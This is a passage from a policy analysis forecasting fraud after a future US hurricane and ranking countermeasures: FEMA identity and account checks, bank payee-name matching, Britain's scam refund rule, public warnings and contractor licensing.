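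| Measurement | Forecast range | Result that would show the forecast is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improper share of household aid, in a random sample with visits to addresses | 3% to 20% | A rate outside the range |
| Share of fraudulent claims that relied on forged documents | Up to half | Well over half |
| Aided households that lost money to a scam | 0.2% to 2.3% | 5%, or no more than among similar households elsewhere |
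| Money that fake appeals collected | $0.5 million to $30 million | Payment companies find much more |
| Share of disaster-themed scams that are additional | 25% to 55% | Total fraud in the affected counties doesn't rise, or rises by as much as the themed scams |

The sample of aid payments would be the most valuable test, and it could start early. After Katrina, FEMA awarded about half of the aid within three months and over 90% within six, according to the records Lin and colleagues used. An audit six months after the storm would therefore cover most of the money. Ordinary reporting would be much slower because the Department of Homeland Security publishes its error rates after a two-year delay. Figures for a hurricane in autumn 2027 would appear in 2029 or 2030, and only if the department added household aid to the programmes it tests.

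An improper share inside the range wouldn't show that the forecast is right about AI, because weak checks alone could produce it. To estimate AI's contribution, auditors would have to record how each false claim got through. If most passed because a stolen identity matched the records, AI's factor for benefit fraud should be close to 1. If reviewers accepted convincing leases and utility bills for homes the claimants never lived in, the factor should be higher, though how much higher would depend partly on how many of those claimants could have forged the papers without AI.

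Testing the forecast for survivors would take a survey that also covers similar counties the hurricane missed.

A rise in complaints that mention AI would be weak evidence either way. The FBI did not record AI as a feature of complaints before 2025, and people may mention it more often because they have heard more about it. By the end of 2027, the FBI will have three years of these figures. If it released them by month and state, researchers could see whether AI-related losses rise faster in states hit by a hurricane than elsewhere in the country.

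## Where the fraud can be stopped

The forecast depends most on how well FEMA checks claims, but those checks do nothing about fake appeals or dishonest builders. An offender has to complete every step of a crime script to get paid, so blocking any one step can stop the fraud. AI makes some steps much easier and barely affects others.

### The steps in a fake relief appeal

| Step | What the scammer needs | What can block it | When it must be ready |
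| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Set up a front | A web address with the storm's name, or an old account with a new name | Registrars and platforms watch for storm names | Before landfall |
| 2. Open a way to collect | Payment account, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet | Payment company checks who is collecting, and for whom | Before the disaster |
| 3. Reach donors | Advertisements, posts, live streams, e-mails | Platforms remove them | First hours and days |
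| 4. Persuade donors | A story, pictures, perhaps a conversation | Public warnings, charity registers | Before the disaster and in the first days |
| 5. Take the money | A transfer, card payment, gift card or cryptocurrency | Name check, bank warning, delay | Before the disaster |
| 6. Cash out | Time to move the money | Receiving bank freezes the account | Before the disaster |

AI helps fraudsters mainly with steps 3 and 4. It is less useful for collecting and moving money, except when forged papers help someone open an account. The Katrina task force found that charity scams start around landfall and last four to six weeks, so a measure that officials begin designing after the storm will probably come too late.

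### Removing pages and closing accounts

After Katrina, a Florida man collected almost $40,000 for fake medical flights in two days. If the donations came in steadily, shutting down his appeal after 12 hours would have saved about $30,000, while doing so on the third day would have saved nothing. Speed therefore matters more than the number of pages removed. GAO does not say how long the cloned state emergency websites stayed up before officials got them removed, so we can't tell whether the removal was quick enough.

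A scammer can use software to replace a removed page in minutes, but replacing the account that collects the money is harder because it takes another identity or another accomplice. PayPal's suspension of @TurkeyRelief when its total was $900 is the best example among the documented appeals, but it is only one case.

Fundraising sites could also accept donations to a new disaster appeal but hold the money until the organiser proves a link to a registered charity or to the family named in the appeal. That would delay help for some genuine families, so the site would need to check organisers within a day or two. Nobody seems to know how much money such holds would save.

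In the first half of 2026, 58% of British scams in which customers sent the money themselves began on online platforms and 16% through telecoms networks, according to banking data in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Each channel accounted for 33% of the losses. In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the trade body UK Finance asks Ofcom, the communications regulator, to put the toughest duties on the largest platforms. UK Finance represents the banks that currently pay the refunds, so it has an interest in sharing the cost, but the figures support its argument.

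### Warnings and the test of better fakes

All 13 federal agencies that GAO interviewed about scams said they did some prevention work, such as consumer education. GAO reports that after disasters this includes posters at recovery centres, phone alerts and a FEMA web page that corrects rumours, such as the claim that applying for aid costs money. In one state, police carry printed cards listing warning signs. Officials told GAO that prevention is necessary because recovering money after a scam is difficult or impossible. That is a good reason to try education, but GAO gives no measure of how well it works.

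Credit Connect's *£629.3m stolen by fraudsters in 2025* (2025) reports that British cases of scammers impersonating the police, banks and others fell by 16% in the first half of 2025 and losses fell by 14%, and it partly credits education campaigns. But banks were also strengthening their controls at the time, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall was due to education. The German phishing experiment is less encouraging, since about 10% of staff clicked on the personalised emails despite a recent warning.

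Some of GAO's advice asks people to spot a fake, and some asks them to do something that works however good the fake is.

| Advice in GAO's list | Relies on spotting a fake? | Value as synthetic media improve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watch for poor spelling, poor grammar and basic web design | Yes | Almost none |
| Distrust emotional appeals that say little about how the charity will use the money | Yes | Low, since AI can write a spending plan |
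| Ask officials for identification | Mostly | Low, and GAO notes that titles and uniforms are easy to fake |
| Get references from a contractor's past customers | Partly | Lower, if the scammer invents the customers |
| Look the charity up in an official register | No | Mostly unchanged |
| Call the organisation on a number you know is right | No | Unchanged |
| Refuse to pay for a FEMA inspection or application | No | Unchanged |
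| Hold back the final payment until the work is done | No | Unchanged |

Advice to look for spelling mistakes may now do harm, because people who follow it may take a well-written page as a sign of honesty. Software can't do the checking for them either. The detectors that Zhou and Zhan tested did little better than guessing on disaster posts.

A register helps only if the donor also pays through the charity's own website. Otherwise a scammer can use a real charity's name, as the Texas brothers did with the Salvation Army, and a donor who checks the register will find that charity listed.

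Warnings can also make people too suspicious. GAO points out that when scammers pose as FEMA staff, survivors may become wary of real FEMA staff, which delays the survivors' recovery. Repeated warnings about impostors could have the same effect, so a good warning should give people a way to confirm that a caller is genuine.

### Checking the name on the account

Since 2020, British banks have compared the name a customer types for a new payee with the name on the receiving account, and warned the customer if they differ. The service, Confirmation of Payee, covers more than 99% of Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant bank transfers, according to *Learnings from Europe's Fight Against Payment Fraud* (Crawford, 2025). Australia began a similar check in July 2025, and banks in the eurozone had to introduce one that October.

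The check works best when a scammer uses a name the payer trusts but substitutes another account number, as Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* explains. It would catch a cloned state website that asked for a transfer to the state but gave the scammer's account number. It would miss a scammer who opened an account in the name of "Hurricane Relief Fund" and asked donors to pay that name. It also does not cover payments by gift card or cryptocurrency.

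Published results for Confirmation of Payee, which checks a payee's name against the account, mostly measure things other than fraud. *Shaping payments in Australia*, an article on the website of the British payments operator Pay.UK, reports a 59% fall in claims over payments sent to the wrong account, mainly by mistake. Finextra's *What Australia's Confirmation of Payee means for the future of fraud prevention* says the Netherlands reported 81% less impersonation fraud, but the figure is second-hand. In Latvia, 68% of people had noticed the check, and half of those said it had helped prevent a wrong transfer.

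Payment Expert (2026) reports that in Britain, scams that redirect a payment, such as false invoices and impersonation, fell from more than half of losses to authorised payment scams in 2020 to under a quarter. They also fell to their lowest level in years, so their share didn't shrink only because other scams grew. A name check should stop these scams, though banks introduced other controls over the same period.

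The main objection to payee checks is false alarms. ABBL's *Verification of Payee successfully implemented across Luxembourg's financial sector* reports that 14% of transfers there produced "no match", 19% a close match, and 7% no result. In the UK, scams take about £116 of every £1 million sent by Faster Payments. If the same share of Luxembourg's transfers were scams and every scam triggered a "no match" warning, only about one warning in 1,200 would involve a scam. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* cautions that frequent mismatches may lead customers to ignore later warnings.

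Customers at one Australian institution abandoned more than 570,000 payments after a "no match" result, according to Australian Payments Plus' *Businesses come on board as Confirmation of Payee enters its second year*. More than 10,000 of these payments, or about 2%, were going to accounts listed on the Australian Financial Crimes Exchange, through which banks share fraud data. The rest must include typing errors and payments to scam accounts that nobody had listed yet, in unknown proportions.

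### Delaying suspicious transfers

Delaying a payment gives the customer time to reconsider and the bank time to call. British payment firms have added holds on risky payments since 2023, but Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) does not measure their effect separately. One firm that introduced holds along with better monitoring and clearer warnings said its losses were about 50% lower than it had forecast. This figure is hard to interpret because the firm made the forecast itself and changed several things at once.

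Payment delays could be a particular problem for disaster survivors. A family that has just lost its home may need to pay deposits to a new landlord and a new builder, perhaps from a borrowed phone in another town. Those payments may look a lot like a scam to a bank's software. A Frontier Economics study, which did not look at disasters, found that customers faced more friction, mostly on higher-risk payments, but found little evidence of wider harm.

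If a newly opened account suddenly receives hundreds of small payments, the receiving bank can delay withdrawals without troubling the donors. A genuine local fund would have the same pattern, so the bank would have to ask its organiser for proof that the fund is real.

### Britain's refund rule

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims of *authorised push payment* scams, in which a scammer tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The limit is £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half, so receiving banks now have a reason to look for scammers among their own customers. Frontier Economics evaluated the rule for the Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced it.

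The evaluation used data from 19 firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments. It counted scams by the date they happened, included only those that victims reported within six months, and adjusted for a summer peak. In the first year of the rule, losses were about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower than in 2023. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics instead looked at where the rule had changed incentives most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. This fits the theory that liability made firms act. Extreme rates also tend to fall on their own, but the worst firms had been receiving 25 to 40 times as much as the best, which is probably too large a gap to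 be mostly chance.

Displacement is a bigger problem for the result, because the rule does not cover international transfers. Losses to scams that used them rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that £39 million increase, the net fall in losses would be £34 million a year, less than the £44 million to £56 million the rule adds to firms' costs. This is the least favourable reading, because some of the increase would have happened anyway and domestic scams might have grown without the rule. Frontier Economics estimates a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year, which it considers conservative.

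More recently, losses to authorised payment scams rose 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, and cases rose 25%, according to UK Finance data reported by Business Quarter. In its reply to the evaluation, UK Finance (2026) objected that counting by transaction date gives an incomplete picture, because victims of investment and romance scams may take a long time to realise what happened. UK Finance instead counts cases when banks close them, so its totals include some older scams. But 69% of the 2026 cases were purchase scams, which are usually discovered quickly, so the number of scams probably did rise. The refund rule seems to have reduced losses at first without stopping scammers from trying more often for smaller amounts.

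Refunds have improved. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms returned 88% of eligible losses in the 18 months to March 2026 and closed 82% of claims within five working days. They refunded 65% of all losses in the evaluation, including those the rule doesn't cover, up from 54%. But in a survey for the regulator, over a third of victims said they had got nothing back, and about half of those had never asked for a refund.

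There is little sign so far of the carelessness or invented scams that critics of refunds worry about. Firms rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and 0.5% of claims by value because the customer was lying. But only 24% of consumers had heard of the rule in January 2025, so most had no reason to change their behaviour. Some firms also suspect more false claims than they can prove.

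A disaster would show up several gaps in the rule:

- Firms may deduct up to £100 from each claim, so someone who gave £50 to a fake appeal might get nothing back. Firms that had not joined an earlier voluntary refund scheme made a deduction in 93% of cases.
- The rule excludes disputes over the quality of work, and a builder who does a little bad work before disappearing can make a scam look like such a dispute.
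- It does not cover cards, cash or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

Banks can't make the deduction for some vulnerable customers, which might help survivors. But firms apply this rule inconsistently, classing between 2% and 38% of claimants as vulnerable. The regulator plans to formally consult on the rules in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

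### Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre

Australia has tried to coordinate the banks, platforms, police and regulators that each see part of a scam. Its National Anti-Scam Centre collects scam data from all of them, runs joint operations and issues alerts. Bagdoyan told Congress that the government credits the centre with a 13.1% fall in reported scam losses between 2022 and 2023. The centre opened only in July 2023, so it can't have caused all of that year's fall. Reported losses also depend on how many people report.

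The idea suits disasters because a fake appeal leaves small traces in many places. One donor's bank sees a $50 payment, a platform sees an advertisement, and a state office receives a complaint. The United States has no government-wide strategy against scams, although the FBI told GAO in 2025 that it planned a working group to develop one.

### The steps in a false aid claim

| Step | What the offender needs | What can block it | When it must be ready |
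| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Choose a name and address | A survivor's stolen details, or a stranger's home | Very little, after years of data breaches | Before the disaster |
| 2. Register | A name and number that pass the identity check | The same check online, by phone and in person | Before the disaster |
| 3. Establish a link to the home | Matching records or a convincing lease | Property and address records | Before the disaster |
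| 4. Show damage | Photographs or a statement | A visit, or aerial images from another source | First weeks |
| 5. Name an account | A bank account or prepaid card | Match the account holder to the applicant, and limit claims per account | Before the disaster |
| 6. Move the money | A few hours or days | Receiving bank freezes the account | First days |
| 7. Claim again | The registration that has already worked | Cross-checks between programmes, sample audits | During rebuilding |

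After Katrina, GAO submitted undercover applications that FEMA's website rejected and its phone line accepted. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of step 2. The lower rate of improper payments after Sandy also supports record checks, though less strongly.

Checking records cannot stop a thief who uses a real survivor's details, so the account check at step 5 matters more against stolen identities. The group accused over the 2017 hurricanes allegedly put about 16,000 payments of $500 on hundreds of prepaid cards. If the payment system had allowed one claim per card, fewer than 1,000 payments would have gone through, and the loss would have been under $500,000 instead of $8 million. The group could have bought more cards, but buying and registering 16,000 would have been much more work. Honest households rarely need more than one claim per account, so the limit would delay few people.

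Checks at steps 2, 3 and 5 do not depend on anyone noticing a forgery, unless records fail to match and a reviewer accepts a document instead. A home visit removes much of that risk, but inspectors need weeks to reach everyone after a large storm.

### Who gets wrongly refused

Record checks are hardest on honest applicants whose papers are missing or out of date, such as renters and heirs, and on survivors whose identity a thief has already used, like the family from the Palisades fire.

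In the forecast's middle case, about 90,000 false claims and 1.7 million honest ones would get through after the hurricane without a new record check. A check that stopped 80% of the false claims and 5% of the honest ones would stop 72,000 false claims and 85,000 honest ones. At $2,800 a claim, stopping the false claims would save about $200 million, but more than half of the claims the check stopped would be honest.

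What happens to the 85,000 wrongly stopped households matters as much as the check's accuracy. If one in ten gave up, 8,500 families would lose about $24 million in aid in total, and the other 76,500 would get their money late. Cutting the rate of wrongful stops to 2% would reduce the number of households affected to 34,000. These rates are invented, and FEMA could improve on them by publishing how many applicants fail each check and how many of those later prove they were genuine.

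Name checks at European banks are a rough guide to possible error rates. In Luxembourg, 14% of ordinary transfers came back as "no match", a rate that ABBL says depends largely on how accurately customers record payees' names. Aid applicants would be typing their own names, so fewer should fail to match. But if even 3% of 1.8 million households failed to match their own accounts, 54,000 would need another way to get paid.

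An agency can limit the harm by always following a failed check with another check instead of refusing the applicant. FEMA already has staff at disaster recovery centres, where applicants can show identification in person. When two people claim the same address, an appointment there would often show which one is the thief, and a forger working from another state would probably not turn up. Agencies should also avoid treating AI-written text as a sign of fraud because, as Zhou and Zhan note, a genuine victim may use a language model to correct or translate a message.

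### Contractors and the long rebuilding

Contractor scams can last for years, so there is time to set up controls even after the disaster, though this can happen slowly. *No Relief For Maui Wildfire Survivors Losing Thousands To Contractors* (Nolan and Gopal, 2026) reports that homeowners rebuilding in Lahaina after the 2023 fire have lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to unlicensed or unreliable contractors, and that officials had held nobody accountable. *Maui Poised To Hire Investigator Focused On Post-Wildfire Contractor Fraud* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more victims came forward after that story appeared, and that Maui now plans to hire an investigator for contractor fraud, more than three years after the fire.

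Homeowners can check a contractor's licence, and prosecutors can easily prove that someone worked without one. The man who took deposits in Sarasota County had no licence, and 37 of the counts against him were for unlicensed contracting. But a scammer can use someone else's licence number. After the 2018 California wildfires, one gave a construction company another contractor's number and received $17,000 before the company found out. If a construction company can miss this, a tired homeowner easily could. Calling the licence holder on the phone number in the state's register would expose the trick.

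Capping deposits reduces how much a scammer can take from each victim. If the law had capped deposits at $1,000, the Sarasota contractor could have taken at most about $38,000 from his 38 contracts instead of over $100,000, assuming his customers knew about the cap and refused to pay more. A cap could hurt honest small builders, who use deposits to buy materials that are often expensive after a storm. To avoid this, homeowners could pay the supplier directly or put the deposit in an account that releases it as the work progresses. GAO's cases show how these scams work but not whether licensing or deposit rules reduce them, since GAO did not compare states.

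Scammers can use AI to write a contract and invent reviews, but not to raise a legal limit or put their names in a state register, so AI makes little difference to either rule.

### Ranking the measures

The table ranks measures by the strength of the evidence and the size of the losses they could affect. The loss figures come from the forecast's middle case with AI, before subtracting displaced fraud.

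| Rank | Measure | Losses it could affect | Evidence | Relies on spotting a fake? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Identity and address checks on every application route | $257 million in benefit fraud | Undercover tests, lower error rates after Katrina | Only when records fail to match |
| 2 | Account-name matching and limits on claims per account | The same $257 million | Past cases, and bank data on mistaken payments | No |
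| 3 | Home visits for larger payments | The same $257 million | Audits that found false addresses | No |
| 4 | Making banks share the cost of refunds | $47 million in scams on survivors and donors | 21% fall in Britain's first year, with possible displacement | No |
| 5 | Contractor licensing and deposit limits | Part of the $43 million in scams on survivors | Individual cases | Mostly no |
| 6 | Closing collection accounts and removing pages | $4 million in scams on donors | Individual cases | Partly |
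| 7 | Public warnings | $47 million | Officials' opinions, and trends with other causes | Often |

Britain's refund rule is the best-measured option in the table, but it ranks fourth because it could affect far less money. Even if it reduced all scams on survivors and donors by 21%, it would save about $10 million. The real figure would be lower, because many of those victims would have paid by card, cash or gift card, which the rule doesn't cover. Reducing improper payments from 8.56% of aid to the 3% estimated for Sandy would save about $167 million.

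Ranking by total dollars gives little weight to how hard a loss hits one household. A government that cared most about survivors would put refunds and contractor rules first, though there is very little evidence that the contractor rules work. A state could test a cap on contractors' deposits by introducing it before the next hurricane and comparing complaints per damaged home with those in a neighbouring state that had no cap.
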